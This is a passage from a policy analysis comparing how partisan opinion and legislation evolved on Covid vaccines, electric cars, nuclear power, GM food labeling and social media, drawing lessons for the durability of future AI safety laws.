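Opinion on Covid vaccines moved in weeks. In July 2020, before any vaccine was available, Gallup began asking adults whether they would agree to get a free one approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first three rows below come from Gallup (2021). The last comes from Gallup's *More in U.S. Vaccinated After Delta Surge, FDA Decision* (2021), which counts people who had received a dose or planned to, so its figure is only roughly comparable.

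| Percent willing, vaccinated or planning to be | Democrats | Republicans | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2020 | 53 | 49 | +4 |
| Late November 2020 | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| Late December 2020 | 83 | 45 | +38 |
| Mid-September 2021 | 97 | 60 | +37 |

The parties' figures in December 2020 were almost the same as in July. The parties had begun far apart, come together briefly, and separated again. The gap between them grew by 34 points from September to December, or about 11 a month, which would look like the fastest polarization of any issue in living memory to someone who saw only the data from September onward.

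Party cues explain the September figures fairly well. Republican willingness to get a Covid vaccine had fallen to 37% by late August, then rose to 49% after Trump began saying one could be ready by Election Day. Democratic willingness fell at about the same time, so voters in both parties seem to have reacted to Trump's claim. Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she wouldn't take a vaccine on Trump's word alone, according to The Hill's *Willingness to get COVID-19 vaccine up 13 points since September*.

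Democrats may also have worried about safety, since regulators might rush the review of a vaccine that a president wants before an election. Willingness to be vaccinated fell even among people who weren't strong partisans. It dropped 32 points among non-White adults between July and September, compared with 10 among White adults. Some of that difference reflects party, but a long history of medical mistreatment could make the same news more alarming to Black Americans.

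The change of president affected vaccine willingness less than it affects views of the economy, which routinely flip when the White House changes hands. Between October 2016 and February 2017, Republicans' score on Gallup's index of economic confidence rose by 73 points, and Democrats' fell by 23. But Republicans were less willing than Democrats to be vaccinated under both Trump and Joe Biden. The gap between the parties reopened mostly after Biden had won the election but before he took office, and no vaccine was in use until the middle of December.

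From then until September 2021, willingness rose by about 15 points in each party. The Delta variant was spreading, and 29% of workers told Gallup that their employer would require vaccination, up from 19% a month earlier. The FDA also gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval in August. The share of adults who said they were waiting for approval or other reassurance about safety then fell from 5% to 1%, so approval seems to have satisfied the few people who were waiting for it.

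Trump could claim credit for the vaccines, which his administration had paid companies to develop at great speed, but that gave him little authority over the doubters in his own party. When he recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed. Evidently, a leader can help shape how his voters see an issue and still be unable to change their minds later.

### From mandates to a missing committee

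On September 9, 2021, Biden announced that federal workers would have to be vaccinated and that large private employers would have to require vaccination for their staff. The final rule for private employers allowed regular testing instead. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked that rule but let a separate mandate for health workers stand. Congress made the military drop its own requirement at the end of 2022. Biden lifted the mandate for federal workers in May 2023, and his administration withdrew the one for health workers soon afterward.

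The Supreme Court, a divided Congress and the fading of the emergency ended the vaccine mandates within two years, without a change of president. Unlike the climate laws, the mandates came after voters had already split, and they required millions of individuals to do something they objected to.

The new administration mattered more for the system that recommends vaccines. Since 1964 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had relied on a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became Trump's health secretary in 2025 and dismissed all 17 members that June. He appointed replacements, but by the fall of 2026 the committee wasn't functioning, so the new season's Covid vaccines went ahead without its usual recommendation, according to *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?* (McCrear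 and Goad, 2026). An FDA committee that chooses which variant the vaccines should target had met as normal in May.

The CDC's advice changed more than once. In October 2025 it dropped its recommendation that everyone get a Covid vaccine and left the choice to patients and their clinicians. But its *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination Guidance for People Who Are Not Immunocompromised* (2026) recommended the new vaccine for all adults, while still leaving the decision for most children to parents and health professionals. Two days later, the Associated Press reported that decisions on vaccine policy had nearly stopped (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*).

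The almost unchanged adult guidance therefore understates how much federal policy shifted with the change of power, because a recommendation depends on people to update it and programs to carry it out. *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, describes one result of the paralysis. The administration did pursue other vaccine projects. In October 2026 it announced a clinic for people with health problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected side effects, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*.

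The committee is the closest thing in these cases to a federal office that tests AI models. It had a technical job and had served under presidents of both parties for six decades, but a health secretary still dismissed all its members in a day.

### Electric cars: a division inherited from climate

Most voters first noticed electric cars as a remedy for climate change, an issue that already divided the parties. In April 2021, 54% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans told Pew they would seriously consider an electric vehicle as their next car. Kennedy and Kikuchi give the results of all six surveys since then.

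| Percent who would seriously consider an electric car | Democrats | Republicans | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 54 | 23 | +31 |
| May 2022 | 58 | 23 | +35 |
| June 2023 | 56 | 20 | +36 |
| May 2024 | 45 | 13 | +32 |
| May 2025 | 48 | 18 | +30 |
| March 2026 | 47 | 17 | +30 |

Over five years, interest in electric cars fell by 7 points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties changed by only 1 point. Most of the fall came between 2023 and 2024. Gallup found that the gap narrowed from more than 50 points in 2023 to 40 in 2025. In March 2025, 71% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans owned an electric car or said they might ever buy one, according to Gallup's *U.S. Electric Vehicle Interest Steady at Lower 2024 Level* (2025). Two years earlier, the Democratic share had been 11 points higher and the Republican share slightly lower, according to *Interest in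 electric vehicles dropping*, from the think tank American Experiment.

Electric cars are still a partisan issue, though. In a 2026 poll, 71% of Republicans but only 32% of Democrats said that gasoline cars were more reliable than electric ones, according to YouGov's *Americans are becoming less likely to see gas cars as cheaper*. The gaps on safety and maintenance costs were similar. But Gallup found that 55% of Republicans owned or would consider a hybrid, 24 points more than for a fully electric car, so their objection can't be to batteries as such.

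### Tesla after Musk entered politics

Elon Musk, who runs the electric carmaker Tesla, endorsed Trump in July 2024, spent heavily on his campaign, and then led the administration's effort to cut the federal government until May 2025. Pew asked its question in May 2024, shortly before the endorsement, and again in the spring of 2025, while Musk was still working for the administration. The share willing to consider an electric car rose from 45% to 48% among Democrats and from 13% to 18% among Republicans. Any effect of Musk's politics on how either party saw the technology was too small to prevent a slight recovery in both.

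The share of people with a favorable opinion of Tesla, however, fell by 16 points between 2023 and 2025, to 42%, according to Jalopnik's *Republicans Are Now Even Less Likely To Buy An EV*. In November 2025, 86% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans disagreed that Musk was a good ambassador for electric cars. *Republican opposition to EVs may be softening, poll finds* (Ferris, 2026) reported that most voters who planned to buy an electric car in 2026 did not have a good opinion of Tesla. People who liked electric cars had evidently learned to separate them from Tesla.

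Musk may have made electric cars a little more acceptable to Republicans. The share of Republican voters who agreed that electric cars were for people who see the world differently from them fell from 59% in 2023 to 49% in November 2025, according to InsideEVs' *EV political divide is shrinking*. The survey's sponsor, EVs for All America, promotes electric cars and had an interest in this result. Used Car News' *Firm Releases New EV Research* attributes part of the change to Republicans' favorable view of Musk, but the end of the 2024 campaign, in which Trump had attacked rules on electric cars, could explain it just as well.

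### The end of the tax credit

In 2008, President George W. Bush signed the law that created the federal tax credit for electric cars. The credit was worth up to $7,500, and the Inflation Reduction Act extended it to 2032. In 2025, another Republican president, Donald Trump, signed a budget law that ended it early, for cars bought after September 30 of that year.

Congress also voted to cancel federal permission for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and Trump signed the resolution in June 2025. California sued, but the episode shows that state rules that depend on federal consent are vulnerable when power changes hands in Washington.

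Voters had hardly polarized further when all this happened. In 2022, 70% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted the federal government to encourage the use of electric cars. By March 2026 the shares were 60% and 21%, according to Pew Research Center's *How appealing are electric vehicles and hybrids to Americans?* (2026), so the gap had narrowed from 42 percentage points to 39. On the thermostatic account, support for encouragement should have risen once the government withdrew it. There is no sign of this, at least in the first six months, although about half of car buyers said the end of the subsidies made them less likely to choose an electric car.

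Republicans ended the credit because they won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024, wanted money to pay for tax cuts, and had few voters who would miss it. A gap of 30 or 40 points was already wide enough for that to happen without growing further.

### Speed, trigger and fate compared

| Case | Change in G | Speed | Likely trigger | Fate of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cause of climate change | +20 to +62 (2001–2026) | 1.7 points a year | Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats | No emissions cap passed; the EPA revoked its 2009 finding in 2026 |
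| Wind and solar before fossil fuels | +26 to +55 (2020–2026) | About 5 points a year | Fights over Biden's energy policy; energy costs | Congress cut back the 2022 subsidies and the older wind credit in 2025 |
| Covid vaccination | +4 to +38 (September–December 2020) | About 11 points a month, mostly a return to July's gap | Trump's Election Day promise, then his defeat | Mandates ended by 2023; the expert committee stopped working by 2026 |
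| Considering an electric car | +31 to +30 (2021–2026) | None | Climate division that predates the series | Congress ended the tax credit in 2025 |

By this measure, opinion on AI has moved quickly. The gap in distrust of AI companies changed by 13 points in the 18 months to February 2026, or nearly 9 points a year. Confidence in the government to regulate AI changed at about 19 points a year. But rates over short periods can mislead, as the vaccine figures show, and confidence in the government partly follows the pattern of Gallup's economic index, which swings whenever the presidency changes hands. If the 13-point change was a single jump after Trump's return, the gap on companies could stay where it is for years, as the gap on electric cars has.

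AI safety has most in common with climate. In both cases, experts warn of greater harm later unless the government restrains powerful companies now, and opponents say that restraint would help China. About the same share of Republicans think AI is developing too fast (54%) as blamed humans for warming in 2001 (52%), although the questions measure different things. AI may also resemble climate around 2020, when the parties disagreed about how serious the problem was but majorities of both supported wind and solar. In 2026 the parties differ by more than 20 points on how worrying AI is, but barely differ on government testing in the Maryland survey. Republican support for wind and solar held up for about a decade despite the disagreement about climate, then fell by more than half in six years.

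AI safety has one advantage over climate policy. Limits on emissions threatened coal and oil jobs in Republican states and could raise fuel prices for everyone. A requirement to test frontier models would directly affect a handful of companies, few of which have many workers in those states. This could change if towns come to rely on taxes from data centers, because the owners of those centers could then present a safety rule as a threat to local revenue.

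Covid vaccines most resemble AI safety in that voters have to trust officials about something they can't check for themselves. Few people can judge a clinical trial or a safety evaluation, so they may go by a president's boast or a rival's doubt instead. If Trump promised just before an election that a new model was safe, Democrats might well doubt him, as they did over vaccines in September 2020. But ordinary people don't have to do anything when an AI model is tested for safety, whereas under vaccine mandates they had to accept an injection or risk their jobs. AI rules are unlikely to provoke that kind of resistance unless they restrict what people can do with AI themselves.

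The parallel with electric cars is that voters' opinions of individual companies can split by party. Opinions of OpenAI and Anthropic already do, though in different ways, and a chief executive who joined an administration could do to an AI company's reputation what Musk did to Tesla's. The Pew figures suggest that such a scandal might barely change views of AI itself. The electric car tax credit is a less comforting precedent. A Republican president had signed it into law and the gap between the parties on electric cars was stable, yet Congress ended it within a year of the election.

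## Nuclear power, genetically modified food and social media

Nuclear power, genetically modified food and social media each alarmed a large part of the public, but none has divided the parties as deeply as climate change. The resulting laws differ widely. In the United States, a nuclear power plant needs a federal license to operate, genetically modified food needs at most a label, and Congress has passed very little on social media despite years of complaints from both parties.

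### Nuclear power: a gap that mostly stayed open

Both parties backed the civilian nuclear program when it began. Harry Truman, a Democrat, signed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, and Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, signed its replacement in 1954, which let private companies own reactors under a federal license. Democrats fought parts of the 1954 bill because they wanted a bigger role for public utilities, but few politicians in either party doubted that the country should build reactors. In 1974 Congress decided that the same agency shouldn't both promote and regulate nuclear power, so it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate it. The commission has five members, and no more than three may come from one party.

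In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in a 1977 CBS News poll to 46% within weeks of the accident. The parties' leaders then moved apart. In their 1980 platforms, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while Republicans called for faster use of nuclear power. Democrats didn't endorse it in a platform again until 2020, by which time climate change had become a reason to support it.

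Support for nuclear power has grown in both parties since 2020. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that the share who favor more plants rose 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, which left the gap between the parties almost unchanged. Results differ on other questions, including those in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

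| Percent in favor | Democrats | Republicans | G | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More nuclear plants (Pew, 2025) | 52 | 69 | −17 | Up 1 point since 2020 |
| Federal encouragement of nuclear power (Pew, 2026) | 38 | 54 | −16 | Up 6 points since 2022 |
| More emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, 2026) | 42 | 52 | −10 | Down since 2021 |
| Use of nuclear energy (Gallup, 2025) | 46 | 74 | −28 | Up since 2023 |

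The last gap is the widest partly because Gallup counted independents separately on that question, which leaves only the firmer partisans in each group. The other three polls grouped independents with the party they lean toward. The 6-point increase that Kennedy and Kikuchi found on federal encouragement is close to the most that sampling error could produce.

The gap between the parties narrowed on only one of the four questions. Democratic support for more emphasis on nuclear power rose 10 points in five years, while Republican support rose less. Republicans drove the recent rise in support for using nuclear energy. Democratic support on that question has passed 50% only four times since 1994 and has never gone above 54%. Democratic support has recovered on some measures, but Republican support has also risen and is still higher on all of them.

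Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026) found that most Americans only somewhat favor or somewhat oppose nuclear energy, which would help explain why politicians can cooperate on it. The report also calls polarized opinion on nuclear energy a "myth", but that is hard to reconcile with a 28-point gap, and the firm has long polled for the nuclear industry. In Pew's survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favored more plants, a difference nearly twice as large as the one between the parties.

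Politicians have come much closer together than voters have. In 2024 the House voted 393 to 13 and the Senate 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which Joe Biden signed that July. The act cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and told the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. A year later, Republicans kept the nuclear tax credits when they cut those for wind and solar. Some Democrats remain unconvinced, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025), but New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, wants new plants there.

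This new agreement on nuclear power may not extend to particular sites. In March 2026, 59% of Republicans told Gallup they would favor a nuclear plant in their area, and 59% of Democrats said they would oppose one. Technology companies now want nuclear power for their data centers, which could make nuclear power less attractive to Democrats, who oppose data centers more than Republicans do.

### Why nuclear licensing survived

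The nuclear licensing system survived the accident, the loss of public support and eight changes of party in the White House from 1977 to 2025. Of the three cases, it is also the closest to the strictest proposals for regulating frontier models, because a reactor operator needs a regulator's approval before starting the reactor.

After the Three Mile Island accident, an inquiry appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners with a single administrator who would answer to the president. Carter and Congress instead kept the commission and gave its chair more power. Nobody with much influence proposed letting companies run reactors without a license, and neither side of the nuclear debate had much reason to. Opponents wanted stricter licensing, while supporters wanted it to be faster and cheaper.

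The nuclear industry also benefited from federal licensing. A 1957 law limits the liability of licensed reactor operators for an accident, and few utilities would have risked building a reactor without that limit. Federal licensing also protected them from state safety rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of reactors, though states could still refuse new ones on economic grounds. A company that sought to abolish federal licensing would have put both protections at risk.

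The system of nuclear regulation survived, but people who wanted more nuclear power did not get it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, and the number in operation fell from 111 in 1990 to 94 in 2025. Regulation was only one cause, since costs had also soared and utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence is less secure than the requirement that reactors be licensed. In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders to expand nuclear power, one of which required the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its Democratic members, Christopher Hanson. A president can therefore change how the commission judges reactors without asking Congress to end licensing, much as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. changed vaccine policy through a committee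 that still formally existed.

### Genetically modified food: shared worry, weak label

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually to resist insects or weedkiller. Americans worried about eating them, with almost no difference between the parties. In a 2014 survey, 57% of adults called GM food unsafe to eat, and Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans or between liberals and conservatives. Pew's *The New Food Fights* reports that in 2016, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said GM food was worse for people's health than other food. By 2018 the national figure had reached 49%, according to Pew's *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods*.

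Some questions about food do divide the parties. In the 2014 survey, 39% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats thought food grown with pesticides was safe. GM food may have avoided this split because no prominent leader in either party built a campaign around it, and because Democrats from farm states often sided with the growers.

In a December 2014 AP-GfK poll, 66% of Americans favored requiring manufacturers to label products with genetically modified ingredients and 7% opposed it, as PBS's *Poll finds Americans support GMO food labeling* reported. Support was 71% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. But at a congressional hearing that month, members of both parties were less keen than the public, according to CBS News. Many doubted that a mandatory label was honest when there was little evidence of danger.

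The pressure on Congress came from Vermont, whose labeling law took effect on July 1, 2016. A state with about 625,000 people could push Congress to act because food companies don't make separate products for one state. Companies had to start changing their labels nationwide, and they feared that other states would pass laws with different requirements, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *New Bioengineered aka GM Food Disclosure Law* (2021).

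Their first choice was a federal law that would override state labeling laws without requiring any disclosure. The House passed such a bill in 2015, but a bill by the Republican senator Pat Roberts failed in the Senate in March 2016. Roberts then negotiated with Debbie Stabenow, the senior Democrat on the agriculture committee. Agri-Pulse's *GM labeling compromise wins Senate OK* (2016) reports that Stabenow considered some mandatory disclosure essential to winning enough Democratic votes. In exchange, companies could put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone, whereas Vermont required words on the package.

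The Senate passed the compromise 63 to 30, with seven Republicans against it. The Democratic caucus split almost evenly, with 21 in favor and 23 against. Sherrod Brown voted for it, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont voted against it. The House then passed it 306 to 117, with 81 Democrats and 36 Republicans opposed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016). Agri-Pulse's *Historic GMO labeling compromise clears Congress* (2016) called it a sweeping victory for farm groups, food companies and the biotech industry. President Barack Obama signed it on July 29.

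State labeling laws became unenforceable immediately, but the federal requirement could not take effect until the Department of Agriculture wrote the details, as National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* pointed out at the time. The department finished its rule in December 2018, and companies didn't have to comply until January 2022. For almost five and a half years, neither Vermont nor the federal government could enforce a general labeling requirement.

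The rule had large gaps when it arrived. Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* describes the main ones:

- Refined oils and sugars need no label if nobody can detect altered DNA in them. About 90% of American corn, soybeans and sugar beets are genetically engineered, and people mostly eat them as oil, syrup and sugar.
- Up to 5% of an ingredient can be genetically engineered by accident. The European Union allows 0.9%.
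- The government can audit a company and publish what it finds, but the act gave it few other means of enforcement.

The federal law was stronger than Vermont's in some ways. It covered the whole country, and Mintz's *Senate Passes Bill Requiring Labeling for Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) notes that it had fewer exemptions. Without Vermont's law, Congress might well have passed nothing, or the 2015 House bill. But the department expected the federal law to save $190 million to $565 million a year, mostly because companies would avoid a patchwork of state laws, and expected no benefit to health or the environment.

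The courts may still bring stricter federal labels. In October 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the exclusion for refined foods, reasoning that food can contain altered DNA that a test fails to detect. It also struck down the options to disclose by scannable code or text message, according to Hightower (2026) in *9th Circuit Court tells USDA’s Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that the department now has to rewrite the standard by 2028. The department's lawyers have called the error on refined foods minor and argued that it could readopt the same rule on a different legal basis, according to Begley, Schultz and Howard (2026) in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*.

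Shared worry gave Congress a reason to act, but it didn't determine what the law contained. Only 16% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans cared a great deal about GM food, while food companies cared about the details of the law. The same could happen with AI safety, since most voters support testing but few may follow what a test has to include.

The weak label may also have a more innocent explanation. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reported in 2016 that experts agreed GM food was safe, so lawmakers could reasonably see a strict label as a needless burden. Stabenow said it was "not a health and safety issue". That argument is harder to make about frontier AI models, because many of the people warning of danger also build the technology.

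An AI bill that overrides state laws on the day it passes, but leaves an agency to write the national standard later, would create the same kind of gap, a period when neither applies. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the national standard takes effect.

### Social media: one target, opposite complaints

Politicians of both parties courted social media companies until about 2016. Many Democrats turned against them after Russian agents used Facebook to try to influence that year's election. In 2018 they learned that Facebook had let a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, collect the personal data of up to 87 million users. Republicans mostly complained that the companies suppressed conservative opinions. In a 2020 Pew survey, 90% of Republicans thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views, compared with 59% of Democrats.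 Republicans' anger grew when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump in January 2021.

These complaints led both parties to object to the same law. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the sites choose to remove. Biden said in January 2020 that Congress should revoke it, and Trump vetoed a defense bill that December partly because it left Section 230 in place. But Biden wanted the companies to remove more falsehoods and Trump wanted them to remove less, so a reform that satisfied one would have made the other's problem worse.

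Newton (2026) writes in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Congress held about four years of angry hearings from 2018, heard from a Facebook whistleblower, and produced a 450-page report on competition. It passed no general privacy law, no new antitrust law and no reform of Section 230. According to Newton, the only result was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced.

Congress has passed some laws regulating online platforms with almost unanimous support. In 2018 it removed Section 230's protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including those made with AI. Large technology companies endorsed both laws, which dealt with narrow harms that neither party defended.

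The Kids Online Safety Act had a broader aim and has fared worse. It would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger bill, but House leaders never brought it to a vote. Some Republicans feared that officials would use it to suppress conservative speech, and some Democrats feared that it would restrict material that helps gay and transgender teenagers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lobbied against it.

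Courts and states have done much of what Congress didn't. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico accepted that a platform's addictive design can cause harm. Section 230 did not block these claims because they weren't about users' posts. In 2026 state attorneys general won a settlement from Meta worth roughly $17 billion, along with time limits and notification curfews for teenagers.

Meanwhile, the parties kept changing their positions on the industry. The Biden administration sued big technology companies under antitrust law and warned about social media's effects on mental health. According to The Bulwark's *Dems to America*, this helps explain why the industry moved toward Trump in 2024. Some Democrats tried to win the companies back before deciding to oppose them. On children's safety, Semafor reported in June 2026 that Democrats had mostly led the efforts against social media, while many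 of the loudest voices on children and AI were Republicans. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic representative, told Semafor that the way forward was to treat the issue as a matter of public health instead of speech. That makes sense, since the parties' disagreement was about speech.

### Will AI follow the same path?

Casey Newton published his column two days after the 2026 midterms. He thinks Democrats won a mandate against the AI industry but risk wasting it as Congress wasted its anger at social media. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) He lists three mistakes to avoid, which Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes:

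- Having no clear goal. Nobody agreed on what "safe" social media meant, and "safe" AI is just as vague.
- Having no plan B. Democrats can't overcome a filibuster or a veto alone, and the industry will ask for preemption.
- Working in silos. More than 800 local groups are fighting data centers, but they rarely talk to the parents of children harmed by chatbots or to the political committees that support AI safety.

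Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, expects the same outcome for a different reason. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) blames the industry's money and both parties' habit of giving in to it. She took part in the private forums on AI that Senate leaders of both parties held in 2023. The forums led to a "roadmap" of concerns for committees to consider, but no legislation. She predicts that the companies, having lost their Republican allies in Congress, will now spend heavily to win over Democrats.

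The two social media laws that passed had both a clear goal and the industry's consent, so they don't show which one mattered. The children's bill is a better test, because its supporters were fairly united and some companies, including Microsoft and Snap, backed it. It failed anyway, which suggests that a clear goal isn't enough when a few leaders can stop a vote and some of the richest companies want them to.

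AI safety has an advantage over social media because Democrats and Republicans who want the government to test frontier models want roughly the same thing, whereas they wanted opposite things from Facebook's moderators. The First Amendment is also a smaller obstacle to a rule about whether a model can help build a weapon than to a rule about moderating posts. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer, whom Newton cites, predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

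The advantage shrinks if "AI regulation" must cover chatbots for children, layoffs, electricity bills and political deepfakes in one law. Deepfakes would bring back the argument about who decides what people may say. Newton's warning about vague goals applies most strongly to a broad law like this, and would apply less to a narrow bill on testing. But he also argues that Congress has much less time than it had with social media, because most industry leaders expect hugely powerful systems within about two years.

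### Can agreement last, and can a gap close?

The lessons for AI seem to be that the parties can keep agreeing without producing a strong law and that a partisan gap can close again, though neither lesson holds in all three cases.

| Case | Agreement lasted without a strong law | A partisan gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No: the strong law came first and outlasted the agreement | Largely among politicians, but not among voters |
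| GM food | Yes, at least until 2016, the last year with figures by party | No gap to close |
| Social media | Yes, as shared hostility to the companies | No: the parties still want different things |

The first lesson is well supported but not very reassuring. Voters agreed about GM food for years, yet many of them would have needed a phone to read the label they eventually got. Agreement can even last because nobody has yet proposed anything with serious enough drawbacks to break it.

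The second depends entirely on nuclear power, where it applies mainly to Congress. Democratic politicians came to support reactors because of climate change, without adopting the Republicans' reason. Something similar could happen with AI if, for example, Republicans came to value testing as protection against Chinese sabotage. But the 2024 votes were to lighten nuclear regulation, so the parties can also come to agree in a way that safety advocates wouldn't welcome.

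Nuclear power suggests a third possibility, that a strict rule can outlast bipartisan agreement if Congress passes it early enough. Passing it early can't be sufficient, since Congress cut off the wind power tax credit, which also began with support from both parties. The difference may be that wind companies could only lose their credit, while nuclear companies had their own reasons to keep the license.

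## What helps a law survive a change of party control

Congress had to pass a law to end the wind tax credit, but the health secretary disabled the vaccine committee without changing a word of any statute. Rules can fail in four ways, and the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Barack Obama signed in 2010, has been through all of them:

- Repeal: Congress ends a law or part of it. In January 2013 it abolished the act's program of long-term care insurance, which had never enrolled anyone.
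- Amendment: Congress keeps a provision but changes what it does. In 2017 it cut the tax penalty for going without insurance to zero.
- Loss of funding: The law stands, but the agency has no money to carry it out. In 2014 Congress restricted the money for payments the act had promised to insurers that lost money. The insurers sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them about $12 billion.
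- Non-enforcement: Officials stop applying the law. In 2013 Obama's own administration put off the requirement that large employers insure their workers.

Scheffler (2024) uses the term "ghosts" for the parts of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts removed or scaled back, and traces them partly to a trade-off between getting a law passed and making it last. For example, unions disliked the act's tax on expensive employer health plans, so Democrats delayed its start until 2018. Congress then postponed the tax twice more and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. The House had voted 419 to 6 for repeal. An AI law that delayed its strictest duties to win votes would risk having them repealed before they took effect.

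### Do laws with support from both parties last longer?

Bipartisan support may not make a law last longer, even though a party has less reason to undo a law that its own members voted for. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined how soon Congress amended major laws, and found that those made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Amendment was more likely if a law had passed under divided government, when no single party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, or if the House and Senate had been ideologically far apart. They attribute this to a unified coalition's ability to write the law it wants and protect it against later changes.

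Votes from the other party don't necessarily weaken a law. Amendments can strengthen one, as Congress did with the Clean Air Act in 1990. Divided government is a poor stand-in for a bipartisan vote, because most major laws get votes from both parties whether government is divided or unified. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee identified 254 policy priorities of the majority parties in Congress over about 30 years. According to the University of Maryland, the majorities clearly achieved only 10 of them, or 4%, without support from the minority party's members and top leaders. In *Nonparty Government*, Curry and Lee found that lawmaking is about as bipartisan as it was in the 1970s. With so few party-line laws to compare, it is hard to measure how much the other party's votes help a law last.

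*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed the federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to die when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been at their creation. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms, cited the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He said that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or dying in each of its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, about 60% to 66% of programs would get through their first decade intact (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%).

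Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead used old newspapers and reference books to identify major repeals between 1877 and 2012, then modeled how long laws survive. In *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015), Ragusa reports that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity roughly tripled the predicted probability of a repeal (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, unity made no difference.

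That measure suggests a moderate risk of repeals in 2027. Counting each chamber separately, Republicans were in the minority 9 times out of 10 in the five Congresses before 1995. Democrats, who will take over in January, were in the minority 6 times out of 10 in the last five. To repeal anything, they will also need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

A law can survive a change of party control even when the new governing party never supported it and has long been united against it. Ragusa and Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse* opens with the example of the Affordable Care Act, which no Republican voted for in 2010. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the act before winning full control in 2017, but then failed to repeal most of it.

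*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) applied a survival model to executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that a change of party in the White House made revocation more likely. Orders signed under divided government lasted longer, probably because a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate ones. The main effects are weaker without Ronald Reagan's 1986 revocation of more than 360 orders at once, most of them long obsolete, which accounted for nearly a quarter of all revocations in the data.

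Many executive orders survive a change of president. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents had altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31%. New presidents are selective about which orders they revoke. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Presidents have less reason to revoke an order that has already been carried out, such as one that transferred land, than one that requires officials or companies to keep doing something, such as an order that makes AI companies report their test results.

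The studies seem to conflict over divided government, which makes statutes less stable but executive orders more stable. This may be because a president can write a cautious order alone, while a law passed under divided government has to satisfy people who want different things and may reopen the bargain later. The studies also measure different kinds of failure. A law shaped by both parties could attract more amendments but fewer attempts to repeal it, and none of these results rules that out. Avoiding repeal would be little comfort to supporters of AI testing if an amendment let companies choose what to measure. Such laws are also more likely to end up in court, according to research by Zilis and coauthors.

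### How a law gains defenders

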